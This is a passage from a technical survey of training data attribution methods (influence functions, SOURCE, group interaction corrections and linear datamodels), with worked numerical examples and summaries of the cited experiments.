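where p is the model's predicted probability for the example. The method already has H⁻¹, so the correction needs no further matrix inversion. To estimate the effect of a group, the method adds up its members' rescaled estimates. A single Newton step for the whole group would be more accurate, but every new group would need its own inversion.

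Rubinstein and Hopkins tested the method on five classification tasks: cats or dogs, dogs or fish, trucks or automobiles, spam or ordinary email, and natural or artificial sounds. They trained only a logistic regression, on fixed features such as the outputs of an existing image network. They removed between 0.1% and 5% of the training examples, refitted the model and measured how its test predictions, test loss and loss on the original training set changed. The rescaled estimates were nearly always close to the true changes, while the ordinary estimates were typically too small.

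When the researchers shrank a dataset of film reviews but kept the number of features the same, the ordinary estimates became less accurate and the rescaled ones stayed accurate. This fits the leverage formula, since average leverage rises when there are fewer examples per parameter. A strong penalty on large parameters made the two methods agree. The penalty adds curvature that doesn't depend on the examples, so removing an example changes the Hessian less.

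The method may also help find poisoned data. In one experiment, the researchers added a mislabelled picture to the training set and estimated how removing it would change the prediction for that picture. The influence function tended to underestimate the change, and the rescaled estimate was much closer to the actual change.

They also prove a bound on the difference between the rescaled estimate and the Newton step for the whole group. The bound grows as k² for k removed examples, and its constant is small if different examples' gradients and Hessians point in nearly perpendicular directions. The theorem does not directly bound the estimate's error relative to retraining, though Newton steps are usually accurate for logistic regression. The experiments do not include a neural network that learns its own features.

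### The dispute over neural networks

Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, started with networks small enough that they could invert the Hessian exactly. For one that classified iris flowers with a single hidden layer of five units, the rank correlation between estimated and actual influences was 0.97 when it was trained with weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, and 0.508 without it. Widening a network from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and adding layers also lowered it.

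In a convolutional network with 2,600 parameters, trained with weight decay on handwritten digits, the correlation ranged from 0.38 to 0.92 depending on the test image. These figures are for the training images with the highest influence scores, and agreement was significantly worse for images with lower scores. In very deep and wide networks such as ResNet-50, the estimates were often wrong.

Basu and colleagues attribute much of the problem to the Taylor approximation, partly because both the error and the curvature at the final parameters increased with depth. But the drop from 0.97 to 0.508 also coincided with a change in what the formula estimates. Without weight decay, the Hessian had no inverse, so they added 0.001 to the curvature in every direction, which is called damping. Damping has little effect on the estimated movement where the curvature is 1, but makes it eleven times smaller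 where the curvature is 0.0001.

Their retraining runs also started from the already trained parameters, whereas leave-one-out retraining normally starts from scratch. Bae and colleagues measured the effects of such differences.

### Five sources of disagreement

Bae and colleagues started with leave-one-out retraining and changed it in steps until it became the influence-function estimate. They removed 20 randomly chosen examples, one at a time, and measured how far each step moved the network's outputs on the training data. The table gives the average distances for three networks: one with two hidden layers trained on pictures of clothes, a ResNet-20 trained on handwritten digits, and a small transformer language model.

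| Term | Change it measures | Clothes | Digits | Language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-start gap | Retraining starts from the trained parameters instead of the original starting point | 2.97 | 4.43 | 57.9 |
| Proximity gap | A penalty keeps the parameters close to their trained values, which corresponds to damping | 0.385 | 4.06 | 30.8 |
| Non-convergence gap | The model stays close to its own current predictions instead of continuing to fit the labels | 0.408 | 4.94 | 61.7 |
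| Linearization error | A linear approximation replaces the network, and a quadratic one replaces the loss | 0.000 | 0.001 | 5.0 |
| Solver error | An approximate algorithm such as LiSSA replaces the exact inverse | 0.007 | 0.002 | 3.3 |

For logistic regression, all five terms were zero to three decimal places. For the neural networks, the first three terms accounted for most of the disagreement. The transformer had the largest linearization error in absolute terms, but that error was only about 3% of the sum of the transformer's five terms.

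The warm-start gap arises because a large network has many minima, and the one that training reaches depends on where it starts. The non-convergence gap arises because most networks stop training before they reach a minimum. If such a network continues to train without z, most of the change comes from the additional training. Bae and colleagues checked this by continuing training twice, once with z and once without it. For a network trained on handwritten digits, the influence estimates had a rank correlation of −0.14 with the change in test loss after continued training without z, and 0.53 with the difference in test loss between the two runs.

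The linearization error in the table covers less than the linearization error of leave-one-out retraining. It measures only how nonlinear the response is when the penalties keep the model near its trained parameters. A strongly nonlinear effect of retraining from scratch could show up in the first three terms instead. The table also compares the terms only with each other. A linearization error of 0.001 is small next to a gap of 4, but it could still be large relative to the predicted effect of the example.

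Some results differ from those of Basu and colleagues. Linearization error fell as the network became wider, and depth had no clear effect on any of the terms. Weight decay reduced the total disagreement in both studies. Removing a larger share of the training data sharply increased linearization error.

### The proximal Bregman response function

After the first three changes, retraining has become a different problem, whose solution Bae and colleagues call the proximal Bregman response function. This is the quantity, introduced in the first section, that influence estimates predict better than they predict retraining. Let θₛ be the trained parameters and p(x; θ) the model's output for input x. For an example z in a training set of N examples, the problem is to find the θ that minimizes

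(1/N) Σ D(p(xᵢ; θ), p(xᵢ; θₛ)) − (1/N) ℓ(z; θ) + (λ/2) ‖θ − θₛ‖².

The first term keeps the predictions on the training data close to what they were. D is the Bregman divergence, which measures how far the loss at one prediction lies above the tangent line drawn at the other. For the squared loss, it is half the squared difference between the predictions. The second term rewards a higher loss on z, and the third keeps the parameters near θₛ.

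Without the second term, θₛ is an exact minimum of this expression, even if the original training stopped early. The classical derivation therefore works again and gives a parameter change of

(1/N) (G + λI)⁻¹g.

G is the Gauss–Newton Hessian, which includes the curvature of the loss with respect to the model's outputs but omits the curvature of the outputs with respect to the parameters. For common losses, G has no negative eigenvalues, so adding λ makes it invertible. Many implementations already used this damped formula to approximate H⁻¹g, and it is the exact derivative for the new problem.

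For linear regression at its minimum, with λ = 0, the response function equals the leave-one-out effect, so the linearization error on the example's own prediction is the difference between hr/(1 − h) and hr. In neural networks, the response function and the leave-one-out effect differ. For the ResNet-20 on digits, the influence estimates had a rank correlation of −0.06 with leave-one-out retraining and 0.76 with the response function. For LeNet, an older and smaller image network, these correlations were 0.12 and 0.52, so influence estimates do not always match the response function closely.

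Bae and colleagues propose judging influence estimates against the response function, because this separates computational errors from differences in what one is trying to measure. They argue that many uses don't require the exact effect of retraining. In a digit dataset with 10% random labels, for example, they found more than 80% of the wrong labels by inspecting the 20% of images with the largest response-function effect on their own loss. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) adopt the same interpretation for language models.

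However, many users want to know what retraining would do, such as a developer deciding whether to delete a set of documents before the next training run. The response function instead holds the model near its present predictions, including any that it learned because of the documents. If an early example helped a network form a feature that it now uses widely, adjusting the finished network to unfit that example may leave the feature in place. The good agreement shows that the formula and its implementation are sound for the local problem, but not that they are useful to this developer. A later paper with the same first author calls the connection between influence functions and retraining "tenuous" for neural networks.

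### SOURCE

That later paper, *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (Bae, Lin and colleagues, 2024), introduces SOURCE, a method that accounts for part of the training run without storing every step. SOURCE divides the run into segments and assumes that, within each segment, the average Hessian and the average gradient of each example stay constant. It also treats the random variation at different steps as independent.

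For a segment of K steps with learning rate η, average Hessian H̄ and average gradient ḡ, the propagation series then has a closed form. The accumulated effect of leaving out the example is approximately

(1/N) (I − exp(−ηKH̄)) H̄⁻¹ḡ.

This is the influence-function formula with a factor for the finite length of the segment. In a direction with curvature σ, it multiplies the gradient by (1 − exp(−ηKσ))/σ instead of 1/σ. For 100 steps at η = 0.1, the multipliers are:

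| Curvature σ | Influence function | SOURCE, one segment | Influence function with damping 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 6.32 | 5.00 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 9.52 | 9.09 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 9.95 | 9.90 |

In directions of high curvature, the segment is long enough for the effect to settle, so SOURCE agrees with the influence function. In flat directions, the multiplier cannot exceed ηK = 10, because 100 steps at a learning rate of 0.1 cannot move the parameters any further. Adding damping of 1/(ηK) to the influence function gives almost the same result. This gives users a reason to choose that amount of damping, which they otherwise have to tune by hand.

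SOURCE multiplies the effect of an example used in an early segment by exp(−ηKH̄) for each later segment. If a later segment has ηK = 10, about 90% of the effect remains in a direction with curvature 0.01, but almost none remains where the curvature is 1. The method averages over the example's possible positions within its segment, so it gives the same estimate for an occurrence at the start of a segment as for one at the end. The implementation uses a compressed version of the Gauss–Newton Hessian, which rules out the exponential growth that negative curvature can cause.

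Bae, Lin and colleagues compared SOURCE with TracIn, TRAK, influence functions and a simple measure of similarity between examples. Their models ranged from small regression networks to GPT-2, and they used six saved checkpoints, usually grouped into three segments. With checkpoints from a single run, SOURCE had the highest LDS on every task when the models were retrained on half of the training data. When every method averaged its scores over ten runs, SOURCE still had the highest LDS on every task except CIFAR-10, where it was nevertheless better at finding training images whose removal made the model misclassify a test image.

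SOURCE had a clearer advantage in settings that violate the assumption that the final model is at a minimum of the training loss. In one test, the researchers corrupted some of the labels and stopped training after three epochs. SOURCE did best, and influence functions did worse than TracIn, which they had beaten on models trained for longer. In another test, the researchers trained a model on one group of images and then on another, and estimated how the first group affected the final model. Influence functions cannot separate the two stages. SOURCE scores from a single run typically beat the other methods' averages over ten runs.

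All methods' correlations dropped sharply when the retrained models lacked only one example. Bae, Lin and colleagues see this as consistent with earlier criticism of leave-one-out tests, including Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*. Their LDS averages each outcome over several random seeds, so the results concern average effects rather than the effect on one run, which MAGIC's tests measure. With six checkpoints, SOURCE takes about six times as much computation as an influence function that uses the same Hessian approximation.

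### Shifts in the distribution of trained models

In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues reinterpret influence functions as a way to predict how removing an example changes the distribution of models produced by training with different seeds. Each trained model is shifted by (1/N)H⁻¹g, where H is now the Hessian of the average loss. The shifted models are an approximate sample from the distribution that retraining would produce, even if none of them matches the model retrained from its own seed.

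This view accounts for effects that an average misses. In a small regression task, removing one example changed the mean prediction at a test point the most, while removing a different example changed the distribution of predictions the most. Removing the second example shifted the mean only modestly but made the retrained models disagree much more with each other. For handwritten digits, the researchers used influence functions to find training images whose removal would make a prediction vary less between runs, and retraining without them confirmed that it did.

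Their main argument for the method is the theorem mentioned earlier, by which the derivative of a long SGD run converges to the influence function, plus a component in directions where the loss is flat. The theorem does not need a convex loss, but it has other requirements:

- The learning rates shrink towards zero, slowly enough that their sum is infinite but fast enough that the sum of their squares is finite.
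- The loss and its derivatives are well behaved, and the parameters and their derivatives stay bounded during training.
- Training converges to a local minimum, and does so fast enough. At a saddle point, where the loss curves downwards in some direction, the derivative is likely to grow without limit.
- At the minimum, the example's gradient has no component in the flat directions, and the curvature in all other directions stays above some positive value.

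The influence function leaves out the component in the flat directions, which depends on the path of training. This omission hardly mattered on a small regression task on concrete strength, because the target's gradient had almost no component in those directions. Late in training, the influence-function predictions reached a correlation of about 0.9 with those from the exact derivative, and the correlation was higher for smaller learning rates.

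A second theorem replaces SGD with an idealized distribution in which models with lower training loss are exponentially more likely. In the limit where nearly all the probability lies at the lowest possible loss, shifting each model by its influence function is the best smooth shift for a small enough change in the example's weight. This theorem requires the example's loss to be the same at every global minimum.

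That requirement excludes an important kind of change, in how often runs end at each minimum. Suppose half of all runs end at a minimum where the target is 1 and half at a minimum where it is 3, for an average of 2. If removing an example changes the split to 60% and 40%, the average falls to 1.8 even if neither minimum moves. An influence function estimates only a small shift from where each model ended, so it predicts no change.

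Both theorems concern small changes in weight, so they don't remove linearization error when the weight drops to zero. They do explain why the formula can work without a unique minimum if training runs long enough to settle.

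## How examples reinforce or duplicate one another

To predict the effect of removing a group of examples, first-order methods add up the scores of its members. The sum leaves out the interaction, which for two examples a and b is

E(a, b) − E(a) − E(b),

where E is the change in the target when training leaves out the examples in brackets. Here are invented losses for two pairs of examples:

| | Redundant pair | Complementary pair |
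|---|---|---|
| Loss with both examples | 5 | 5 |
| Loss with only one of them | 6 | 10 |
| Loss with neither | 10 | 10 |
| Effect of removing one | +1 | +5 |
| Effect of removing both | +5 | +5 |
| Interaction | +3 | −5 |

Redundant examples teach nearly the same thing, so either can replace the other. Complementary examples help only in combination, such as a text that defines a code word and another that uses it. The interaction between two examples is the loss with both, minus the two losses with only one, plus the loss with neither, so it is the same whether the pair is added or removed. If the target is a loss and the examples are helpful, a positive interaction means redundancy and a negative one means complementarity. Two copies of a harmful example can also have a positive interaction, which means that together they raise the loss by more than the sum of their separate effects.

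First-order estimates add up a separate effect for each example, so they always predict zero interaction between two examples. This is true of TracIn, metagradients and influence functions, however accurately they compute each example's slope. To second order, the interaction between examples a and b is K_ab, their entry in the matrix of second derivatives of the target with respect to the data weights.

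Tests on random subsets rarely expose this problem. If a dataset contains five near-copies of an example, removing a random 1% of the data takes out all five about once in ten billion draws. A method can therefore have a high LDS and still be badly wrong about the effect of deleting the whole cluster. In *Most Influential Subset Selection*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024) ask whether a higher LDS comes from better attribution or only from a closer match to the assumption that effects add up.

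### Removing identical examples

In linear regression, the effect of removing duplicate examples can be calculated exactly. Suppose a model is trained on ten examples with a single constant feature, five labelled 1 and five labelled −1. The model predicts the average label, which is 0. Without the five examples labelled 1, it predicts −1. Each example has a leverage of 0.1, so the influence function predicts that removing each of the five lowers the prediction by 0.1, for a total of 0.5. Removing one of them and retraining actually lowers the prediction by 0.111, and five times that is 0.556. Both totals are only about half the true change of 1.

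In general, removing k identical examples with leverage h and residual r moves the prediction for them away from their label by

khr / (1 − kh).

The derivation is the same as for one example, except that k copies of xxᵀ now leave the Hessian:

(H − kxxᵀ)⁻¹x = H⁻¹x / (1 − kh).

For h = 0.1 and a residual of 1:

| Copies removed | First-order sum | Sum of exact single removals | True change |
|---|---|---|---|
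| 1 | 0.1 | 0.111 | 0.111 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.222 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.556 | 1 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 1 | 9 |

Removing one copy has little effect because the remaining copies keep the prediction nearly the same. The product kh is the copies' combined leverage. When it is close to 1, almost nothing else in the dataset determines the prediction for this input, so the prediction can change a lot when all the copies are removed. Hu and colleagues show that the effect of removing all k copies is k(1 − h)/(1 − kh) times the effect of removing one. This ratio is always greater than k and grows without limit as kh approaches 1. Rescaled influence functions are exact for single removals in linear regression, but they give the third column of the table, so they also miss the interaction.

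For examples that are not identical, the formula needs their cross-leverage, xₐᵀH⁻¹x_b, which is how much the prediction for b rises when we raise the label of a by 1 and refit the model. Let M be a matrix with the removed examples' leverages on the diagonal and their cross-leverages elsewhere. Let r be the list of their residuals and c the list of their cross-leverages with a held-out input. Removing the group changes the held-out prediction by

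−cᵀ(I − M)⁻¹r, where (I − M)⁻¹ = I + M + M² + …

Keeping only I gives the influence function. The later terms appear because removing one example changes the predictions for the others, and therefore their residuals. Keeping only the diagonal of M gives the sum of exact single removals.

### How well sums work for real groups

Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, tried to make the sum of influence scores fail as an estimate of a group's effect. They trained logistic regression models on five datasets: hospital readmissions, spam, pictures of dogs and fish, handwritten digits, and text about chemicals and diseases. For each dataset they built 1,700 groups, each containing between 0.25% and 25% of the training data. Some groups consisted of examples that shared a feature value or were clustered by their features or gradients.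 Others were drawn at random from one class or the whole dataset, or consisted of examples with large positive or large negative influence on a test example.

They then retrained without each group and compared the estimates with the actual changes in a test prediction, a test loss, and the loss on the removed examples. The rank correlations were between 0.89 and 0.99, although the estimates were often much too small. This underestimation was absent only for groups whose removal lowered the test loss. Some of the correlation may reflect group size, since the largest groups were a hundred times bigger than the smallest.

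Naturally arising groups gave similar results. When Koh and colleagues grouped the chemical and disease texts by the simple rules that had labelled them, the rank correlation was 1. Grouping sentence pairs by the crowdworker who wrote them gave correlations between 0.77 and 0.86, depending on the genre of the text.

Their explanation uses the Newton step for the whole group, (H − H_S)⁻¹G, where G is the sum of the removed examples' gradients and H_S the sum of their Hessians. This step closely predicted the actual effect in most of their experiments. The influence function uses H⁻¹ instead, which still includes the removed examples' curvature and so usually makes the estimated movement too small.

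When the group consists of k copies of one example, the Newton step is the influence estimate multiplied by 1/(1 − kh), as in linear regression. The classifiers had a penalty of strength λ on large parameters, which keeps this factor at or below 1 + σ/λ, where σ is the largest eigenvalue of the training loss's Hessian without the penalty. A strong enough penalty therefore guarantees an accurate estimate. But in the experiments, λ was so small compared with σ that this bound allowed much larger errors than Koh and colleagues observed.

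No such limit exists for groups of different examples. For some groups constructed from synthetic data, the estimate had the opposite sign to the Newton step. Estimates can also correlate poorly with Newton steps when all the signs are right. If two groups of copies both have an estimated effect of 0.5, but one has a combined leverage of 0.1 and the other 0.9, the Newton steps are 0.56 and 5. The paper leaves open why the estimates do so much better on real datasets than on these constructions, and whether they also do better for neural networks.

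### Two sources of interaction

The data weights determine the parameters, and the parameters determine the target. Either relationship can be nonlinear. Differentiating the target twice with respect to the weights of a and b gives one term for each:

K_ab = u · ∂²θ/∂wₐ∂w_b + sₐᵀH_f s_b.

Here u is the target's gradient, H_f is the target's Hessian, and sₐ = H⁻¹gₐ is the first-order parameter change from removing a. The term with u arises because removing a changes how far the parameters move when b is also removed. In the regression example, this term accounts for the whole interaction between duplicates, because the target there is a prediction, which is linear in θ. When the target is a loss, the term with H_f exists even if the parameters respond linearly, because a loss is a curved function of the parameters.

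Basu, You and Feizi (2019), in *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions*, correct the parameter change. For a group that makes up a share p of the training data, their estimate is

Δθ ≈ (1 − 2p)/(1 − p)² · H⁻¹G + 1/(1 − p)² · H⁻¹H_S H⁻¹G,

and the predicted change in the target is u·Δθ. The product H_S H⁻¹G combines every member's Hessian with every member's gradient, which brings in the pairs. The factors with p appear because the derivation raises the weights of the remaining examples to keep the total weight constant. For a small group they are close to 1, and the formula is the beginning of a series for the Newton step, H⁻¹G + H⁻¹H_S H⁻¹G + …. For five copies with a leverage of 0.1 in a large dataset, the first two terms give 0.75r. This is halfway between the first-order estimate of 0.5r and the true 1.0r.

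Basu and colleagues tested the formula on logistic regression models by removing 1.6% to 60% of the training data. On handwritten digits, it improved the correlation with retraining by more than 40% over the first-order estimate for nearly all random groups that contained over 36% of the data. The correlation improved little for small random groups, but it improved by at least 15% for single-class groups of every size, probably because removing similar examples moves the parameters further in one direction. The formula took an average of 28 seconds per group, compared with 17 for the first-order estimate. For a neural network with two hidden layers, neither estimate correlated significantly with the effects of removing 10% to 50% of the data.

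### Heo's pairwise term

Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, keep the first-order parameter change and correct the target's response to it. With s_S for the sum of the members' parameter changes, the predicted change in the target is

u·s_S + ½ s_SᵀH_f s_S.

Multiplying out the second term gives a contribution κ(a, b) = sₐᵀH_f s_b for each pair and ½κ(a, a) for each single example. If the target curves upwards in every direction, κ is positive when removing a and removing b move the parameters in similar directions. Moving twice as far in the same direction quadruples the quadratic part of the loss change. If the two removals move the parameters in opposite directions, the movements partly cancel and κ is negative.

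For a logistic regression model with two classes,

κ(a, b) = (pₐ − yₐ)(p_b − y_b) · xₐᵀH⁻¹H_f H⁻¹x_b,

where p is the predicted probability of class 1 and y is the label, 0 or 1. The last factor measures how similar the two inputs are, and it is positive for similar ones. The sign then depends on the labels. If two similar examples both have label 1 and the model gives both a probability of 0.8, the first two factors multiply to (−0.2)(−0.2) = 0.04, so the pair is redundant. If the second example has label 0 and a predicted probability of 0.3, the product is (−0.2)(0.3) = −0.06, and the pair is complementary. Similar examples with different labels push the boundary between the classes from opposite sides, so together they fix its position better than either does alone.

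Heo and colleagues extend this to neural networks with many classes, where the derivatives of the network's outputs with respect to its parameters replace the inputs. The signs stay the same if predictions lean towards the correct labels, but the sizes can be very different. If a ten-class model gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 and divides the rest evenly among the other classes, the product of two examples' prediction errors is 0.011 when they share a label and −0.0012 when they do not. For equally similar inputs, redundancy within a class would be nine times stronger than complementarity across classes.

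### Retraining tests of the pairwise term

Heo and colleagues compared their estimator with retraining on six combinations of model and dataset. They used logistic regression and a small network for handwritten digits, and a ResNet-9 for CIFAR-10. The other three models were small networks, one each for classifying pictures of clothes, predicting the strength of concrete, and predicting the severity of Parkinson's disease symptoms.

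They built 50 groups for each combination by choosing a random training example and adding the examples for which the model's output was most similar. Each group had 400 examples, or 100 on the small concrete dataset. They then retrained from scratch without each group and measured the change in average held-out loss.

The new estimator had the highest rank correlation with retraining on all six. Its correlation was up to 0.67 higher than the ordinary influence function's, which is well beyond chance, since a rank correlation across 50 groups has a standard error of about 0.14 when there is no association. The influence function's correlation ranged from strong on handwritten digits to nearly zero on the harder combinations. TRAK and TracIn did about as well as the influence function. Adding the correction from Basu and colleagues to the ordinary estimate gave unstable results, and adding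 it to the new estimator either made almost no difference or lowered the correlation substantially.

These results look very different from the correlations of 0.89 and above that Koh and colleagues found. The new tests use neural networks. They also compare groups of the same size, so an estimate can't score better just by predicting that bigger groups have bigger effects.

The choice of target probably also favours the pairwise term. Training brings the average held-out loss close to a minimum, where its gradient is small and its curvature matters more. The total training loss is an extreme case, because its gradient is zero at the minimum and the influence function therefore scores every example zero, as Hu and colleagues point out. The loss on a single test example often has a much larger gradient, and the pairwise term may then matter less. The tests also measure only the ranking of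 the groups.

### Where the corrections fail

The regression with ten examples shows what each correction contributes. Removing the five examples labelled 1 lowers its prediction from 0 to −1. The target is now half the squared error on a held-out example labelled either 1 or −1.

| Estimate | Change in prediction | Change in loss, held-out label 1 | Change in loss, held-out label −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
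| First-order | −0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| Pairwise term only | −0.5 | +0.625 | −0.375 |
| Parameter correction only | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| Corrected parameters in the curved target | −1 | +1.5 | −0.5 |
| Truth | −1 | +1.5 | −0.5 |

The parameter correction is exact here because all ten examples have the same curvature, so the factors containing p account for everything the removal takes away. When the held-out label is −1, the first-order estimate happens to be right because it underestimates the movement and leaves out the curvature of the loss, and these two errors cancel. Correcting only one of them therefore makes the estimate worse.

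This cancellation may also explain why Koh and colleagues found no consistent underestimation for groups whose removal lowers the test loss. The parameters move further than estimated, which would lower the loss more, but the curvature of the loss makes it fall less. When a removal raises the loss, both errors make the estimate too small.

The pairwise term is zero when the target is linear in the parameters, so it does not correct the estimate for the duplicates in a regression whose target is a prediction. Heo and colleagues say that their term explains why summing individual influences underestimates the effect of removing similar examples, and they cite Hu and colleagues for the underestimation. But the theorems in Hu and colleagues' paper concern a linear prediction, where the whole interaction comes from how the parameters respond to the removal. Even when the target is nonlinear, the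 pairwise term uses the first-order estimate of the parameter change. If the parameters move twice as far as estimated, the term is only a quarter of what it should be.

The parameter correction fails when a small group supplies most of the curvature in some direction. Removing nine copies with a leverage of 0.1 each from a large dataset moves their prediction by 9r, but the two-term formula gives only 1.71r. A full Newton step would be exact for this regression. Neural networks have a further problem. Heo and colleagues point out that the trained parameters need not be a smooth function of the data weights, which makes the second derivative of the parameters unreliable.

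Neither method can predict a move to a different solution. Suppose the loss of a one-parameter model has minima near −1 and +1, and training starts halfway between them. Eleven training examples push the parameter to the right and nine push it to the left, so it ends near +1. Removing any one example shifts the result slightly at most. Removing three of the eleven leaves eight against nine, and training ends near −1. Derivatives at the original solution describe only the loss near +1, so adding more terms to the series would not predict the move.

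When a group of examples teaches a network a feature, removing part of the group may change little if other examples can also teach that feature, while removing the whole group may leave a network that solves the task in another way. This might partly explain the poor correlation that Basu and colleagues found when they removed large groups from a neural network, though problems that affect single examples, such as early stopping, also contributed. The newer tests provide less evidence about such large removals, since 400 examples are under 1% of the image classifiers' training data.

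### The most influential set

Interactions also make it hard to find the group whose removal would change the target most. Statisticians look for such groups to check whether a conclusion depends on a handful of observations. There are too many groups to try them all. Nguyen, Giordano and colleagues (2024), in *Sensitivity of MCMC-based analyses to small-data removal*, calculate that a dataset of 16,560 observations has more than 10⁵⁴ subsets containing 0.1% of the data. At one minute per analysis, checking them all would take around 10⁴⁸ years.

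The usual shortcut is to score each example separately and take those with the highest scores. This finds the best group if a group's effect is the sum of its members' individual effects. Hu and colleagues prove that it can fail even in linear regression when the effect of removing each example is computed exactly, and they describe two ways this happens.

One of these is called amplification. Suppose a dataset contains two copies of an example P, with leverage 0.4, and two copies of an example Q, with leverage 0.05. P and Q have no cross-leverage, and the target is a held-out prediction.

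| Example | First-order score of one copy | True effect of removing one copy | True effect of removing both copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.3 | 0.5 | 3.0 |
| Q | 0.76 | 0.8 | 1.69 |

The copies of Q have the highest scores, but removing the copies of P has a much larger effect. As long as one copy of P remains, it limits how far the prediction can move. A similar problem occurs in outlier detection, where one outlier can hide another.

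The other kind of failure is cancellation, in which removing a second example undoes part of the effect of removing the first. Let a and b each have a leverage of 0.5, with a cross-leverage of −0.3 between them and a cross-leverage of 0.5 between each of them and the held-out input. The model's prediction is 0.2 above the label for a and 1 above the label for b. Removing a alone raises the held-out prediction by 0.2, and removing b alone raises it by 1, but removing both raises it by only 0.75. This is because removing b lowers the prediction for a by 0.6, from 0.2 above its label to 0.4 below. Removing a as well lowers the held-out prediction by 0.25.

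An adaptive method avoids this mistake. It removes the example with the largest effect, refits the model, recalculates the effects and repeats. In the cancellation example, it removes b and then stops, because removing a would now lower the target. Hu and colleagues prove that, in their regression setup, the method finds the best pair when there is cancellation, as long as that pair includes the most influential single example.

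The adaptive method still fails in the amplification example. It first removes a copy of Q. Removing the other copy of Q would then add 0.89, while removing a copy of P would add only 0.5, so the method never tries removing both copies of P, which would change the target by 3. Greedy methods are guaranteed to achieve at least 63% of the best possible value when each new item adds less as the set grows, a property called submodularity. Removing redundant examples has the opposite property, since each removal makes the next one more effective.

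Hu and colleagues compared the adaptive and one-pass methods using linear regression on the strength of concrete, logistic regression on a waveform dataset, and a small neural network on handwritten digits. The adaptive method found more influential groups at every group size. However, it requires refitting the model after each removal, which takes a lot of computation, especially for neural networks. For their neural network, the researchers averaged over five trained models and had to use an approximation that required less computation.

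Basu and colleagues search for a whole group at once by maximizing their second-order estimate, which accounts for interactions between pairs of examples. In their experiment, the groups they found had higher estimated influence than groups of the top-scoring individual examples, especially when the groups were large. But they measured influence with the same estimate that the search maximized, so the result does not show that removing these groups and retraining would change the model more.

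## Predictors fitted to many training runs

Derivatives describe what happens near one training run. Another approach is to train many models on different subsets of the data and fit a function that predicts the target from the subset. This approach doesn't need gradients or assume that training reached a minimum, and it measures the effect of leaving examples out entirely.

### Linear datamodels

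Ilyas and colleagues call such a function a datamodel. Let sᵢ be 1 if the subset contains training example i and 0 if it doesn't. For a training set of d examples, a linear datamodel predicts the target as

β₀ + β₁s₁ + β₂s₂ + … + β_d s_d.

The coefficients serve as influence scores, so the predicted effect of removing a group is minus the sum of its members' coefficients. Fitting a datamodel takes three steps:

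1. Draw many random subsets that each contain a share p of the training set.
2. Train a model on each subset and record the target.
3. Find the coefficients that minimize the average squared prediction error plus a penalty, λ Σ|βᵢ|.

The penalty sets many coefficients to exactly zero, which makes sense if the prediction for a test image depends on relatively few training images. Without it, datamodels fitted to 300,000 training runs made worse predictions for new subsets than datamodels fitted to 10,000 runs with the best penalty. Ilyas and colleagues fitted the datamodels to predict the margin, which is the network's raw score for the correct class minus its highest score for any other class.

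The CIFAR-10 datamodels used 300,000 networks trained on random halves of the data and another 1.5 million trained on random tenths. Each network in the first set took 17 seconds to train on an A100 GPU, and a machine with eight of these GPUs could train 40,000 a day. The same networks can be reused for every target image, so these runs were enough to fit datamodels for all 10,000 test images and 50,000 training images.

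MAGIC takes three to five training runs' worth of computation per target, so it would need the equivalent of at least 180,000 full runs for these 60,000 targets. If a run on half of the data takes half as much computation, the 300,000 datamodel runs are equivalent to 150,000 full ones. Datamodels are therefore competitive when there are tens of thousands of targets, but they take far more computation than MAGIC when there are only a few.

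### Why the fitted slope differs from the derivative

Saunshi, Gupta and colleagues (2022) show in *Understanding Influence Functions and Datamodels via Harmonic Analysis* that if each example enters the subset independently with probability p and the fit has no penalty, βᵢ is exactly the average effect of adding example i to a random subset of the other examples. The derivative, by contrast, describes the effect of example i when all the others are present.

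For the redundant pair from the previous section, the loss was 5 with both examples, 6 with only one and 10 with neither. Adding one example lowers the loss by 1 if the other is present and by 4 if it is absent, so the coefficient is −p − 4(1 − p).

| Share of data in each subset | Coefficient | Predicted effect of removing one | Predicted effect of removing both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −3.7 | +3.7 | +7.4 |
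| 50% | −2.5 | +2.5 | +5 |
| 90% | −1.3 | +1.3 | +2.6 |
| True effect at the full dataset | | +1 | +5 |

At 50%, the prediction is exactly right for the pair but two and a half times too large for a single example. The coefficient at 50% is also −2.5 for the complementary pair, whose loss is 5 with both examples and 10 otherwise, so a linear datamodel fitted to random halves of the data can't distinguish these two pairs.

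Zhang, Duan and Zhang (2026), in *Efficient Estimation of Kernel Surrogate Models for Task Attribution*, derive the difference for any target with small third derivatives. With K again denoting the matrix of second derivatives with respect to the data weights, their result simplifies to

βᵢ ≈ ∂f/∂wᵢ − ½Kᵢᵢ − (1 − p) Σ Kᵢⱼ, with the sum over all j ≠ i.

The first two terms are, to second order, the effect of including example i when all the others are present. The fitted slope accounts for curvature in the example's own weight, which the derivative leaves out. The last term adds a fraction 1 − p of the example's interactions with the others. If all the second derivatives are close to zero, the slope and the derivative agree. In a nearly linear classification task, Zhang and colleagues found that the fitted slopes correlated at 0.98 with leave-one-out retraining, compared with 0.97 for influence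 functions.

The best subset size depends on the question. For some test images, the CIFAR-10 datamodels fitted to random tenths of the data identified near-duplicates in the training set that the datamodels fitted to halves missed, and for others the reverse happened. Suppose the target is 1 if the training subset contains at least one of five near-copies of a test image, and 0 otherwise. Adding a copy then changes the target only if the other four are absent, so its coefficient is (1 − p)⁴, where p is the fraction of the training data in each subset. This is 0.66 for random tenths, 0.06 for random halves and 0 at the full dataset.

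### How much a linear fit explains

Ilyas and colleagues tested their datamodels on new random halves of CIFAR-10. They trained 100 networks on each half and averaged the margins to remove most of the seed noise. The correlation between the predicted and actual averages was above 0.99. This correlation pools all the test images, and some images have high margins whichever half is used for training, so it partly reflects differences between images. Predicted and actual margins also had a strong linear relationship within each of the three images they plotted individually.

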